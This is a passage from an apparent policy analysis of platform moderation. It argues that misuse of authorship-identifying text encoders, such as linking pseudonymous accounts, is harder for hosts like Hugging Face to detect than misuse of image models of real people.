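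### What these cases show about encoders

None of these removals involved a text encoder. They show that reports can get a model removed, that some copies survive and that the response can depend on press attention. They provide little evidence of how often people misuse encoders, because misuse of an image model is much easier to see:

| | Image model of a real person | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
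| What its page may reveal | The person's name and sample images | A general description and benchmark scores |
| What it produces | Pictures that people can recognise | Lists of numbers that normally stay on the user's computer |
| How a victim might find out | Someone shares a picture | Someone uses the search results against them, usually without saying how they found them |
| What the host can check | Whether the model depicts a real person | Whether it groups texts by topic or author, but not whose texts people will search |

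An absence of complaints about an encoder is therefore weak evidence that nobody misuses it.

Moderators also can't usually rely on publishers to disclose harmful purposes. In Wang and colleagues' study, only one of the 23,947 models was labelled as a tool for hate, harassment or extremism, although 935 were for depicting real people. The publisher of an authorship encoder could describe it as a research model without mentioning stalking.

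Hosted demos would be easier to moderate. If someone built a Space that used an authorship encoder to list the likely second accounts of named forum users, moderators could try it and see the results. The operator could also log what visitors typed, although many searches would look as harmless as they do to the provider of a paid interface.

Hugging Face's privacy rule would probably be most useful against collections of personal data, such as scraped posts, profiles that match pseudonyms to real names, and indexes of people's embeddings. Unlike an encoder, such a collection can contain details that a victim recognises and a moderator can check. Removing the collection would force the next operator to gather the data again, unless someone had already made a copy.
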